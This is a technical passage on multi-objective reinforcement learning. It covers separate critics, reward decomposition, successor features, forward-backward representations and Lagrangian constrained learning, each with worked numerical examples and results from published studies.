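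In general, no real-valued utility can represent strict priority, or *lexicographic order*, even when chance plays no part. Suppose safety and performance can each take any real value from 0 to 1, and safety always comes first. At any fixed level of safety, better performance must raise utility, so each level of safety needs its own interval of utilities. These intervals can't overlap, because the worst performance at a higher level of safety ranks above the best performance at a lower one. Every interval contains at least one fraction, so there would have to be at least as many fractions as levels of safety. But there are more real numbers between 0 and 1 than there are fractions, so no such utility exists.

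*Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) considers preferences under which any chance of a disaster makes an option worse than every safe one. A large penalty can't reproduce this. Suppose an adequate safe outcome has a utility of 0, a better outcome 1, and a disaster −1,000,000. The agent will still gamble on the better outcome if the risk of disaster is less than about one in a million. A larger penalty lowers that threshold but never brings it to zero.

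Preferences with strict priorities break continuity but satisfy completeness, transitivity and independence. In 1954 Melvin Hausner showed that the utilities for such preferences are lists of numbers, in which a later number matters only when all the earlier ones tie. Shakerinava and colleagues extended his theorem to sequences of decisions. Their safety example needs only two numbers, the probability of staying safe followed by performance. They also showed that, with discounting, a finite problem with strict priorities always has a deterministic policy that is best from every starting state. By contrast, a limit on an average penalty may require the agent to choose some actions at random.

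When outcomes are certain and there are only a few possible scores, a single number can still represent strict priorities. If safety is a whole number and performance runs from 0 to 99, then 100 × safety + performance ranks every outcome by safety first and performance second. Shakerinava and colleagues accept that a single reward may be enough in a known, fixed environment. They also warn that strict priorities suit only objectives that should never be traded off. An agent that strictly prioritizes safety would sacrifice any amount of performance for the slightest gain in safety.

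### Does having to choose imply a single ranking?

Defenders of a single reward can reply that an agent has to act, so its choices must reveal one ranking of its options. Separate channels do still leave conflicts to settle, and for any deterministic policy that depends only on the current state, there is a single reward that makes the policy optimal. The designer can give the agent 1 for doing what the policy prescribes and 0 for anything else. But to write that reward, the designer must already know the right action in every state, which is usually what training is supposed to discover. Such a reward also treats a trivial mistake and a disastrous one alike.

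Choosing doesn't always imply a ranking, either. An agent that can't compare its options still has to pick one, perhaps arbitrarily, and its pick doesn't show how the rejected options rank against each other.

Even a complete ranking of policies need not correspond to a reward. When the lorry's goal is applied to averages, it gives every policy a number: 5 for the coin flip, 4 for B, and 0 for A and C. These numbers are utilities of whole policies, and no reward added up step by step can reproduce their order. Strict priorities may even produce a complete ranking that no assignment of numbers can represent. The reply therefore shows that an agent needs some rule for making decisions, but not that it must maximise a sum of single rewards.

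### What separate channels add

Separate channels make it possible to change the trade-off later. Vamplew, Foale and colleagues describe agents that learn a set of policies, each best for a different trade-off, so that people can choose between them without retraining. In one system they cite, the agent watches a person's reaction to each action. If the person seems displeased, the agent apologises, revises its estimate of their preferences and switches to another policy. An agent that learned only from the total reward could not switch in this way.

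Separate scores also let people see which objective was outweighed in a bad decision, and they let the agent apply non-linear rules, such as taking the minimum, directly to its returns.

A single reward can provide some of these benefits if the designer chooses its terms well. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (2026) defends weighted sums because they are easy to interpret and compute with, and because their terms can contain any non-linearity. For the lorry, one term could be the amount that the worse-off village received that day. Abel and Ho also point out that expressive power is only one consideration. Markov rewards work with dynamic programming, a family of efficient methods for planning and learning, and a more expressive goal may be harder to pursue.

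Someone still has to choose the utility function, and people disagree about what it should be. The channels may measure the wrong things or leave out something important. Most multi-objective algorithms are also efficient only with a few objectives, and most research uses two to four. Vamplew, Foale and colleagues note that one standard theory of human values would need ten objectives, and a system with a channel for every person it affects could need far more.

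And as CoinRun showed, a reward that expresses the right goal doesn't guarantee that the agent will learn it.

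## Separate critics for separate rewards

Even when a weighted sum expresses the goal well, a designer can train a separate critic for each term and have the agent add up their estimates when it has to act. The Reward Bases model does this so that the weights can be adjusted as needs change. Most of the AI work keeps the weights fixed and separates the critics in the hope that several simple predictions will be easier to learn than one complicated one.

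### Adding up the critics

The critics in these systems usually learn a *Q function*. Q(s, a) is the return the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and then follows its policy. An agent that knows Q can pick the action with the highest Q value.

Russell and Zimdars (2003), in *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, described the basic design:

1. The designer splits the reward into channels, r = r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ, with any weights already included.
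2. Each critic receives one channel, rₖ, and learns its own function, Qₖ.
3. An aggregator adds up the critics' estimates for every available action.
4. The agent takes the action with the largest total, and all the critics learn from what happens.

Adding up the critics' estimates works better than letting each critic vote for an action. If one critic scores left 10 and right 9, and another scores left 0 and right 9, the vote is tied, but the totals are 10 for left and 18 for right.

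The difficulty is in what each critic predicts about the steps after the next one. In ordinary Q-learning, a critic moves its estimate towards

rₖ + γ max Qₖ(s′, a′)

where the maximum is over the actions available in the next state. This is the best future for channel k alone. It would be the right prediction if critic k chose the agent's actions, but the aggregator chooses them.

Laroche, Fatemi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate the problem with an agent standing between two goals. Say the goals are fruits, each worth 1 and one step away, and the episode ends when the agent takes either. With γ = 0.9, the critics' estimates are:

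| Action | Critic for fruit 1 | Critic for fruit 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take fruit 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Take fruit 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Wait | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.8 |

After a wait, the first critic predicts that the agent will take fruit 1 and the second predicts that it will take fruit 2. Only one of these can happen, but the total for waiting counts both. The agent therefore waits, finds the same totals on the next step, and waits again forever, earning nothing. Breaking ties at random doesn't help, because waiting always has the highest total.

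If the two fruits are worth the same, the agent gets stuck whenever γ is above 0.5. If one is worth 3 and the other 1, it gets stuck when γ is above 0.75. The agent can also get stuck when the episode continues after the first fruit. In a second example from Laroche and colleagues, the agent has its back to a wall and there are fruits two steps away in the three other directions. Each step towards one fruit is a step away from the other two, so for any γ between 0.5 and 1 the agent walks into the wall.

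The remedy is for each critic to predict the reward from the policy the agent actually follows. Russell and Zimdars showed that the agent reaches the best overall policy if each critic uses Sarsa, a learning rule that replaces the maximum with the value of the action the agent takes next. In the two-fruit example, as long as the agent keeps waiting, both critics' estimates for waiting fall towards 0, so the agent comes to prefer taking a fruit. Once it has settled on fruit 1, waiting a step first is worth 0.9 to the first critic and 0 to the second, for a total of 0.9, which is less than the 1 for taking the fruit immediately.

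Sarsa has a smaller flaw. It learns the value of the policy used in training, including any random exploratory moves, which the finished agent may no longer make. Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, instead update every critic with the action that has the highest *total* in the next state, a*:

Qₖ(s, a) ← rₖ + γQₖ(s′, a*)

They proved that each critic converges to the correct value for its own channel when the critics store their estimates in a table. Adding up the n updates gives the total Q on the left and r + γ max Q(s′, a′) on the right, which is the update for a single critic trained on the whole reward. Separate critics of this kind therefore don't change the optimum and can affect only how the agent reaches it.

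A more radical design computes many errors even from a single reward. In *Temporal-Difference Learning Using Distributed Error Signals*, Guan, Verch and colleagues (2024) gave each layer of a neural network its own value prediction and error, as a model of how dopamine might train the nucleus accumbens. No layer passed errors to another. Across 14 standard tasks, the agents often did about as well as conventionally trained ones.

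### A lower ceiling that is easier to reach

If correct critics add up to one ordinary critic, any advantage of having several must come from learning. A critic for one fruit might need only the agent's position and whether that fruit is still there, which is much less than the state of the whole maze. But with so little input, it can't predict when the agent will turn towards another fruit. Laroche and colleagues' proof that joint critics reach the optimum requires every critic to receive the full state, so it doesn't cover critics with these smaller inputs, which offer the largest saving.

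Some designers accept a worse optimum in return for easier learning. In one of their tests, Laroche and colleagues trained networks to learn values for a 5 × 5 grid with five fruits from only 1,000 examples. The networks most easily learned the flawed critics' values, which count each fruit as though the agent were going straight to it. If learned perfectly, these values would have produced clearly worse routes than the standard values. Training a separate output for each fruit made learning even faster.

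The same team compared several rules in Pac-Boy, a maze game with up to 75 fruits and two ghosts that move at random. When each critic predicted the best future for its own reward, the agent failed at γ = 0.9. Pac-Boy went to the middle of the maze and stayed there until a ghost came near. At γ = 0.4 the same critics produced nearly optimal play, because the agent then gave most weight to the closest fruit. Critics that predicted the results of the joint policy also played nearly optimally, at γ = 0.9, after only 10 rounds of training. They were also much less sensitive to noise in the rewards, and did better than the γ = 0.4 critics even when given noise with 100 times the variance.

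A third rule is to predict what would happen if all later actions were random. This removes the two-fruit fault, because every critic assumes the same future behavior. Waiting is then worth about 0.86 in total, so the agent takes a fruit. But planning for random actions also makes the agent stay well away from danger. For example, it would not cross a bridge, because random steps might take it over the edge.

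### Ms. Pac-Man

*Hybrid Reward Architecture for Reinforcement Learning* (van Seijen, Fatemi and colleagues, 2017) describes the best-known system with separate critics, which used random-policy predictions. The system played Ms. Pac-Man, an Atari game in which the player eats pellets in a maze and avoids ghosts. At the time, the game was one of the hardest on the Atari for learning programs.

| Player | Score from the usual start | Score from random points in human games |
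|---|---|---|
| Hybrid Reward Architecture | 25,304 | 23,770 |
| Human | 15,693 | 15,375 |
| Best earlier program | 6,673 | 2,251 |
| Single-critic program given object positions | 2,423 | 589 |

The single-critic program trained on 800 million frames of the game, and the winner on about 150 million. But separate critics were only part of the difference. The researchers had written code to pick out every pellet, fruit and ghost on the screen. The system mostly learned how to get around the mazes, by building close to 1,800 value functions that each predicted how readily Ms. Pac-Man could reach one place on one map by moving at random. To value a pellet or a ghost, it looked up the function for that object's position and multiplied the result by a number the researchers had set, such as 10 for a pellet and −1,000 for a dangerous ghost.

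A simpler experiment by the same team is better evidence about the critics. An agent collected five fruits from ten possible places on a grid, and the researchers trained the same neural network either on the total reward or with a separate output for each place. The network learned clearly faster with separate outputs. When the team rewired it so that each output received information only about its own fruit, separate training improved further, while training on the total got worse.

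Summing the critics also caused a new problem in Ms. Pac-Man. In an early version, scores rose to about 10,000 and then declined during training. When only a few pellets were left, the positive estimates became small but the ghost estimates did not, so the agent avoided ghosts so thoroughly that it had trouble finishing levels. The researchers fixed this by rescaling the total for everything edible to between 0 and 1 and cutting the ghost weight to −10. In effect, this made the trade-off between points and safety depend on how much was left to eat, unlike in the original sum of rewards.

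The system also reached 999,990 points, the highest score the game can display, in fewer than 3,000 episodes. It used an added memory that recorded every sequence of moves that had completed a level without losing a life and replayed it when the level came round again. Replaying the moves works because the game is deterministic from its usual start. The score is not evidence for separate critics, and van Seijen and colleagues note that this memory doesn't generalise.

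Later research kept the separate outputs and changed the learning rule. *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Dimensional Reward Functions* (2021) compares the original rule with the one used in RD², a 2020 method that updates every output using the action that is best for all of them combined. *Orchestrated Value Mapping for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) lets a designer transform each channel differently, which could help in Ms. Pac-Man, where the largest rewards are about a thousand times the smallest.

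### Modular agents with several needs

In Ms. Pac-Man all the channels are points in one game, but Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues (2022) tested separate critics on competing needs in *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives*. Their agent moved around a grid with four resources, each most plentiful in a different corner. It had to keep each of four internal levels near a set point of 5, and all four fell a little at every step. Staying in one corner would satisfy one need while the other three got worse.

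A standard agent learned one Q function from a single reward, the fall in its overall drive. The modular agent had four smaller networks, one for each need, and added up their Q values. Both agents had about 1.09 million parameters and received the same inputs.

The modular agent reached stable levels sooner than the standard agent. It also did as well or better with almost no deliberate exploration, while the standard agent needed a long initial period of random moves to do well. Dulberg and colleagues attribute this to the modules exploring for one another. When the need for water decides where the agent goes, the food module learns about places it would not have chosen.

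Halfway through training, the researchers fixed one internal level at 20, a value neither agent had encountered, so that nothing the agent did could change it. The standard agent then lost control of its other three levels and did not clearly recover, while the modular agent kept them steady. Averaged over 50 agents of each type, the results show that the modular agent was more robust, but the test involved only one stuck level in a small grid world. Separate modules could still each learn the wrong goal, as the CoinRun agent did.

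The agents also differed in more than their number of critics. The standard agent's drive was the square root of the summed fourth powers of its four shortfalls, while each module's drive was the square of its own shortfall. If two needs are each 3 short, the standard drive is √(81 + 81), or about 12.7, but the modules' drives add up to 18. The two agents were therefore maximising different totals, and some of the modular agent's advantage may have come from its reward. Its modules also used ordinary Q-learning, which has the fault shown in the two-fruit example. The researchers had chosen a discount factor of 0.5 to suit the standard agent, and this low value would have kept the fault mild.

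Dulberg's group later tested more environments in *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* (2023). Modular agents again explored without being told to, coped better when the environment changed, and held up better as the number of needs grew. A 2025 review, *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning*, treats the work as an extension of Keramati and Gutkin's theory in which the needs compete when the agent selects an action, rather than being merged into one reward beforehand.

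### Reading the channels

Separate critics let a person see why an agent prefers one action to another. Juozapaitis and colleagues subtract one action's Q value from the other's separately for each reward. Suppose a landing spacecraft can fire its engine or do nothing, and firing scores 8 higher for avoiding a crash, 3 higher for reducing speed and 4 lower for fuel. With a single critic, a person would see only that firing is better by 7.

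With a dozen channels, such a list gets hard to read, so the researchers also compute the smallest set of advantages that outweighs all the disadvantages. Here, avoiding a crash is enough, because its advantage of 8 is greater than the total disadvantage of 4.

They used these explanations to find out why an agent trained with the hybrid architecture's rule kept walking into a wall in a grid world with gold and treasure. The agent stopped directly below the treasure and hit the wall until time ran out. Taking the treasure would have ended the episode. The treasure critic predicted that the agent could still collect the treasure after hitting the wall, and the gold critic predicted that it could go back for the gold. They could see from the separate values that this was the two-fruit problem again.

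In Lunar Lander, a standard test in which a program has to land a spacecraft, two agents with sound critics landed safely. Their explanations showed that their choices depended almost entirely on extra rewards that designers had added to guide learning, such as those for slowing down and approaching the pad, and hardly at all on the rewards for landing and not crashing. Another agent's critics predicted large *positive* totals for channels that contained only penalties, a mistake that a single combined total would have hidden. Juozapaitis and colleagues traced it to the optimiser, which had introduced small errors early in training that later updates amplified.

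These are case studies by researchers who knew what to look for. The method's explanations are accurate only if the critics predict reward under the policy the agent actually follows, which the hybrid architecture's critics do not. The explanations also cover only the channels that someone thought to include. In CoastRunners, a channel for each target would have shown that three targets accounted for the boat's circling, but not that the boat was neglecting the race.

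*Strategy Masking* (2025) uses the same separation to control an agent by masking chosen channels during or after training. If channels are masked after training, the remaining critics may still predict what would happen under the old policy. We saw the same weakness in the thirsty rat, which had learned its values while hungry.

### One robot, several critics

Most recent work with separate critics trains robots, and it combines them differently. The robot has one policy network, the actor. Each critic computes an *advantage*, which measures how much better an action turned out than that critic expected. The training program rescales the advantages and adds them up, and the actor learns from the total:

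A = (A₁ − μ₁)/σ₁ + (A₂ − μ₂)/σ₂ + …

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of each critic's advantages in the current batch of experience.

The rescaling can change what the robot learns to do. Suppose the advantages for walking have a standard deviation of 20 and those for arm movement a standard deviation of 2, both with a mean of zero. If an action has advantages of −10 for walking and +2 for the arm, their sum without rescaling is −8, so training would discourage the action. After rescaling, the sum is −0.5 + 1 = 0.5, so training would encourage it. The designer no longer has to balance the sizes of the rewards by hand, but part of the trade-off now depends on the batch statistics.

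Whether that is desirable depends on whether the original sizes were meaningful. *Scalable Multi-Objective Robot Reinforcement Learning through Gradient Conflict Resolution* (2025) assumes they were, and divides all the advantages by the same number, which preserves their ratios. *GDPO* (2026) rescales each reward separately when training language models, but it compares groups of answers instead of using learned critics.

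*Multi-critic Learning for Whole-body End-effector Twist Tracking* (Elanjimattathil Vijayan, Cramariuc and colleagues, 2025) describes a four-legged robot with an arm on its back. Walking is most efficient with a level body, but tilting the body extends the arm's reach. The team used one critic for walking, one for the arm and one for the timing of the feet, which is rewarded less often. In simulation, the hand strayed an average of 1.8 centimetres from its intended path when the robot stood still and 3.6 when it walked. With the best competing controller, it strayed 3.9 and 4.4 centimetres. The competing controllers differed in much more than their critics, so the comparison supports the system as a whole.

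The robot could also trot in simulation, although it had trained only on a slow walk. The team attributes this to the separate critic for foot timing. But the robot's commands already included the desired height of each foot, and that may have been enough to make it trot.

*Discrete-Time Hybrid Automata Learning* (2025) also uses three critics, for a legged robot that rides a skateboard. *Embrace Collisions* (2025) uses three for a humanoid that touches the ground with its whole body, to keep sparse task rewards from getting lost among more frequent ones.

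It is hard to measure how much of the benefit comes from the critics. *Critic Architecture Matters* (Yardımcı, 2026) compared humanoid robots that had to reach for targets, using either two critics, one for the legs and one for the arm, or a single critic. While standing, the two-critic robot took an average of 6.5 simulation steps to reach a target and the single-critic robot took 22.6, about 3.5 times as long. But the test held every robot's fingers open, and the single-critic robot had spent most of its training moving its fingers. When Yardımcı let it move them in the test, its average fell to 8.3 steps, 1.3 times the two-critic robot's time. The gap in successful reaches per 1,000 steps also shrank, from a factor of two to 14.3 against 12.7.

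Even the smaller gap might not be due to the critics. Yardımcı trained each robot only once, and the two robots had different task sequences and reward weights. Both had separate actors for the legs and the arm. With two critics, each actor learned only from its own critic's advantages, while with one critic a single summed advantage trained both actors. The leg actor in the two-critic robot therefore had no incentive to help the arm, so the objective changed along with the critics. Yardımcı proposes a further experiment that would change only the critic. Yardımcı also cites an earlier humanoid project, CWI, in which replacing three critics with one made the hand track its target less accurately in simulation.

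## Successor features and values that can be reweighted

An agent can have a separate critic to predict each reward. In the same way, it can predict things that carry no reward yet, such as how many cafés it will pass or how often it will hit a wall, and work out their value later.

### Predicting features instead of reward

Peter Dayan, who co-wrote the 1997 account of dopamine as a prediction error, proposed a scheme of this kind in 1993. His *successor representation* predicts, for each state, how often the agent will visit every other state, with later visits counting for less. Multiplying each predicted number of visits by the reward in that state and adding up the results gives the value. If the rewards change, the predicted visits stay correct as long as the agent behaves as before.

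A large environment has too many states for this. Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the states with *features*, φ, a list of measurable events such as picking up an apple. A list of weights, w, gives the reward for one unit of each feature:

r = w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … = φ·w

The *successor features* of a policy, ψ, are the discounted totals of each feature that the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and then follows that policy:

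ψ(s, a) = E[φ(t+1) + γφ(t+2) + γ²φ(t+3) + …]

As in the Reward Bases model, constant weights factor out of the sum, so the value of an action is:

Q(s, a) = ψ(s, a)·w

Everything after the first term in ψ is γ times the same kind of sum, starting one step later. Therefore:

ψ(s, a) = E[φ + γψ(s′, a′)]

where a′ is the action the policy takes in the next state. This is a *Bellman equation*, the condition that correct values also satisfy, with features in place of reward. The agent can therefore learn ψ by temporal-difference learning, with one error for each feature. To learn w, it only has to fit the rewards it observes to the features it observes.

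A DeepMind article, *Fast reinforcement learning through the composition of behaviours* (Barreto, Hou and colleagues, 2020), gives the example of a commuter whose route has a length of 4 and passes a café that scores 3 for coffee and 5 for food. With weights of −1.5 for length, 1 for coffee and 0 for food, the route is worth −3. On a hungry morning the weight on food rises to 1, and the commuter can recalculate the route's value as 2 without learning anything new about it.

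*Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement* (Barreto, Borsa and colleagues, 2018) showed that the features can also be rewards from earlier tasks. Each entry in ψ is then an ordinary Q value for one reward. Reward Bases is the special case with one feature per need and a single policy. The thirsty rat chose the puddle over the corridor because it had only one policy.

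### Choosing among learned policies

*Generalised policy improvement* deals with this by keeping a library of policies, each with its own successor features. Given new weights, the agent considers every available action followed by every policy in the library:

chosen action = the a with the highest value of ψᵢ(s, a)·w, for any policy i

It takes that action, then makes the same comparison in the next state, where a different policy may come out best.

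Suppose a rat walks through two rooms. In the first it can take 3 units of food or 1 of water, and in the second 1 of food or 3 of water. It has learned one policy that always takes food and another that always takes water. With γ = 1, the successor features in the first room, written as (food, water), are:

| Choice in the first room | Then follow the food policy | Then follow the water policy |
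|---|---|---|
| Food | (4, 0) | (3, 3) |
| Water | (1, 1) | (0, 4) |

Now the rat is both hungry and thirsty, so w is (1, 1). Taking food first is worth 4 or 6, depending on what follows, and taking water first is worth 2 or 4, so the rat takes the food. In the second room it takes the water, because water is worth 3 there and food is worth 1. Its total is 6, whereas either old policy would have earned 4.

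Adding separate value functions would give a different answer. A food critic, which assumes the rat follows the food policy, predicts 4 units of food after the first choice. A water critic, which assumes the rat follows the water policy, predicts 3 units of water. The rat can't get the total of 7, because that counts both options in the second room and the rat can take only one. The same fault made an agent wait forever between two fruits. Each list in the table describes the results of one course of action, so all its entries can occur together. If the library has a policy for each fruit, waiting is worth 0.9 under either policy and taking a fruit is worth 1, so the agent takes one.

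Barreto and colleagues proved that, if the predictions are exact, the combined policy does at least as well from every state as every policy in the library. If the estimated values are wrong by up to ε, it can fall short by at most 2ε/(1 − γ). A second theorem compares it with the best possible policy for the new weights:

shortfall ≤ 2/(1 − γ) × (φmax × distance from w to the nearest wⱼ + ε)

Here φmax is the largest norm of the feature vector, and each wⱼ is a set of weights for which the library holds an optimal policy. The theorem assumes that only the reward has changed, while the environment works as before, and that the features can express the new reward exactly. The bound is also very loose. In the two rooms, with γ = 0.9 and exact predictions, it allows a shortfall of 60, while the best possible total is 5.7.

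Experimental results are more encouraging than the bound. In one experiment, an agent collected objects of three types in a set of four rooms, and the value of each type changed at random every 20,000 steps. Over 250 tasks, the agent with successor features earned on average more than twice as much reward as another method for reusing old policies, which earned about twice as much as ordinary Q-learning. In the 2020 work, an agent that had learned only to seek coffee and to seek food had to seek coffee while avoiding food. It immediately did this reasonably well, though it had never practised avoiding anything. Q-learning started badly but eventually overtook it.

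### Where reweighting fails

No choice of weights can express a reward that depends on something the features leave out. The 2018 paper extends the guarantee to such rewards by adding a term for the gap between the true reward and the nearest one the features can express. This term uses the largest gap across all situations, so one rare event that the features describe badly is enough to make the guarantee worthless.

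A poor library causes a different failure. The commuter will never visit café A and then café B without already knowing a route that connects them. Generalised policy improvement evaluates one free action followed by a known policy, so it can miss any plan that needs two consecutive steps outside every known policy. *Neural evidence that humans reuse strategies to solve new tasks* uses this limit to distinguish a learner that reuses policies from a planner that evaluates every option. If the library holds only the best strategies from earlier tasks, the two make different choices on new tasks.

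Successor features are also averages, which makes them a poor basis for non-linear utilities. For example, they can't show that the lorry driver's coin toss leaves one village with nothing every day. Nor would any fixed weights choose the compromise policy B, even if it were in the library. One remedy is to let the weights change with the state. *Predictive representations* (Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues, 2024) describes the Option Keyboard, in which a learned function sets w at each step. A driver who put more weight on the second village after supplying the first could serve both. *Risk-Aware Transfer in Reinforcement Learning using Successor Features* (2021) instead changes how the agent evaluates each policy, to penalise volatile returns, and shows that the theoretical guarantees carry over.

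### One model for any reward

Designers who don't know what they will later ask for can't easily choose the features or the library. Touati and Ollivier (2021), in *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards*, let the agent learn both from experience without any reward. Their *forward-backward representation* has a list of numbers, z, that identifies a policy, and two learned functions. F(s, a, z) describes where that policy leads, and B(s′) describes how to reach a state. Training adjusts them until

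F(s, a, z)·B(s′) ≈ discounted visits to s′ under policy z, relative to how common s′ is in the training data

When someone supplies a reward, the agent averages r(s′)B(s′) over states in its data to get z, then takes the action with the highest F(s, a, z)·z.

This works because a value is the sum, over future states, of how often the agent will visit each state times the reward there. F·B stands in for the visits. F doesn't depend on the future state, so it can be taken out of the sum, which leaves the average that defines z. F·z is therefore the policy's own value for the new reward. The policy is optimal because it always takes the action with the highest F·z, so no other choice of action would increase its value.

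If F and B are exact, the agent gets an optimal policy for every bounded reward. But Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach (2026) proved in *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?* that F and B can be exact only if z has at least as many numbers as there are state-action pairs, which is infinitely many in a continuous environment. With fewer, the value estimates for some rewards are wrong by an arbitrarily large amount. Touati and Ollivier had already warned that the agent treats any reward uncorrelated with B as zero.

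The method does well on many rewards that people care about. An early comparison, *Does Zero shot Reinforcement Learning Exist*, found that it reached 85 per cent of the performance of supervised reinforcement learning when it had good exploration data. *Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models* (Tirinzoni, Touati and colleagues, 2025) used it to control a simulated human body. The resulting model, Meta Motivo, accepts a reward, a pose to reach or a movement to copy, and acts without further training. Data from undirected exploration are of little use for such an unstable body, and with poor data the method tends to collapse into a few bad policies. The team therefore also trained the model to move like people in motion-capture recordings. Meta Motivo was competitive with methods trained separately for each task.

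*BFM-Zero* (2025) uses the same algorithm to control a humanoid robot. *Latent Jacobian Steer* (2026) points out that B receives only the positions and movements of the robot's own body, so the controller can't take a reward that concerns a door, a cube or the force of a contact. *I-BFM* (2026) adds the states of objects and contacts so that rewards can depend on them.

An agent with adequate features can still choose the wrong z. The usual method, least squares, picks the z whose implied reward is closest to the real reward on average. If the best states are rare, the fit mostly reflects the other states and may assign a high reward to a bad one. In *Task Inference Beyond Least Squares in Behavioral Foundation Models*, Tu, Chiang and colleagues (2026) also widen the gap between the implied rewards of good and bad states. This improved performance on 18 of 20 standard control tasks and 42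 of 45 humanoid tasks with frequent rewards, without changing the trained model. With forward-backward representations, the success rate rose from 77.5 to 88.8 per cent in one maze but fell from 51.5 to 45.7 per cent in another.

Zheng and colleagues got a larger improvement from a less ambitious design. In standard training, the prediction targets keep changing because the policies and predictions depend on each other. Their version predicts only what happens under the policy that collected the data, then uses those predictions to choose the best action for the new reward. The same shortcut misled the thirsty rat, but here it improved performance by an average of 24 per cent across ten control domains. An imperfect prediction may be more useful than an ideal one if a network can learn it more accurately.

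### Dopamine as a successor learner

To learn successor features, an agent needs an error for each one:

δⱼ = φⱼ + γψⱼ(s′, a′) − ψⱼ(s, a)

According to one theory, dopamine carries errors of this kind. If reward is among the features, its error is the ordinary reward prediction error, so the theory still explains the classic results. The errors for other features would account for dopamine responses to unexpected sounds and flavours, which the feature-specific model can't easily explain.

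The theory requires an extra assumption to explain one experiment. Researchers activated dopamine neurons while animals learned that one neutral cue led to another. They then paired the second cue with food, and later paired the food with illness. Afterward, the animals responded less to the first cue. A pure successor learner would not have done so, because it learned about the first cue before the second had any connection with food. The theory can reproduce the result if the animals mentally replay the second cue when the food loses its value.

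It is harder to explain how each error could reach the connections that store the matching prediction. Suppose a rat expects punch and gets grape. The errors are +1 for grape and −1 for punch. If dopamine delivers only their sum, which is 0, the rat learns nothing. The theory scales negative errors down to a quarter of their size, which makes the sum 0.75. That would explain a burst of dopamine after the change, but a single positive signal can't both strengthen the prediction of grape and weaken the prediction of punch.

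Nobody knows which dopamine neurons would carry which error, so the theory's simulations add up all the errors for comparison with the recordings. The pattern Stalnaker and colleagues found across neurons could supply the missing detail. Dopamine axons branch widely, which may blur the pattern before other neurons can use it, but simulations suggest that a blurred pattern could still be enough.

### Who sets the weights

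Successor features predict what will happen under a policy, and a separate set of weights determines how good those outcomes are. This makes some mistakes easy to correct. For example, a designer who has put too much weight on speed can lower that one weight without retraining the agent.

Whoever sets the weights largely decides what the agent does. The forward-backward method does not distinguish harmful rewards from useful ones. Reversing the sign of the reward reverses the sign of z, so an ideal model would pursue the opposite goal just as competently.

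An agent that infers its weights from examples can infer the wrong goal. Suppose one feature in CoinRun marks the coin and another marks the end of the level. In training the two always coincide, so weights of (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.5, 0.5) fit the rewards equally well. A designer who knows what the features mean can choose (1, 0), which is an advantage over an ordinary policy network. But learned features such as B don't come with labels. And if a learned function sets the weights, as in the Option Keyboard, the goal depends on how that function was trained, and its training reward can be flawed like any other reward.

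The weights may not contain the whole goal either. Meta Motivo's training favours human-like movement whatever z is, so it may do badly on a reward that requires unnatural movement. The benchmarks for these systems measure how well an agent scores on the reward it receives, not whether that reward was the right one, so high scores are evidence of flexibility but not of goal robustness.

Some designs keep costs apart from rewards, so that a change to one leaves the other alone. Girstl, Mattick and Mutschler (2026), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations*, apply two sets of weights to the same successor features, one for reward and one for cost. The agent takes the action with the highest value of

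ψ·w_reward − λ(ψ·w_cost)

After each episode, λ rises if the total cost was over a set budget and falls if it was under. When a hazard moves, the agent can relearn the cost weights without relearning everything else. In a small navigation task, it adapted to new hazards within a few interactions. *Safety-Constrained Policy Transfer with Successor Features* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) combined a similar multiplier with generalised policy improvement, and its simulated agents entered unsafe states less often. But λ is still a weight, so a large enough reward can outweigh the cost at any moment.

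## Constraints and strict priorities in place of weights

Girstl and colleagues set a limit on cost and find the weight through training. A limit is often easier to state than a weight. A car maker may know how many collisions per million kilometres it will accept without knowing how many minutes of journey time one collision is worth.

In a *constrained decision problem*, each step produces both a reward and a cost, and the agent looks for the policy π that solves

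maximise J_R(π), subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

Here J_R is the expected total reward, J_C is the expected total cost and d is the limit. A problem can have several costs, each with its own limit.

### A price that adjusts itself

The usual way to solve such a problem is the *Lagrangian method*, which turns it back into ordinary reinforcement learning. The agent trains on the reward r − λc, where c is the cost of a step and λ, the *Lagrange multiplier*, is the current price of one unit of cost. After each batch of experience, the training program updates the price:

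λ ← max(0, λ + η(average cost − d))

where η is a small step size. While the agent is over the limit, λ rises and costs hurt more. When the agent is under the limit, λ falls and the agent can pay more attention to reward.

Suppose an agent can follow policy X, with a return of 10 and a cost of 3, or policy Y, with a return of 6 and a cost of 0.5. It can also pick one at random at the start of each episode. The cost limit is 1.

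With a fixed weight w, X scores 10 − 3w and Y scores 6 − 0.5w. The scores are equal when w is 1.6, so the agent follows X below that weight and Y above it. If average cost is instead limited to 1, the agent can do better than always following Y. If it follows X in a fraction p of episodes and Y in the rest, its average cost is 0.5 + 2.5p, which reaches the limit when p is 0.2.

| Rule | Choice | Average return | Average cost |
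|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed weight below 1.6 | X | 10 | 3 |
| Fixed weight above 1.6 | Y | 6 | 0.5 |
| Average cost of at most 1 | 20% X, 80% Y | 6.8 | 1 |
| Lowest cost first, then return | Y | 6 | 0.5 |

No fixed weight makes the agent prefer the correct mixture of X and Y, because at exactly 1.6, X, Y and every mixture of them score 5.2. A multiplier λ produces the correct mixture by moving back and forth around 1.6. If η is 0.1, each batch of X raises λ by 0.2 and each batch of Y lowers it by 0.05. Once λ is near 1.6, the agent follows Y for about four batches for every batch of X, which is the correct mixture on average. But whenever the designer stops training, the agent will be following either X or Y.

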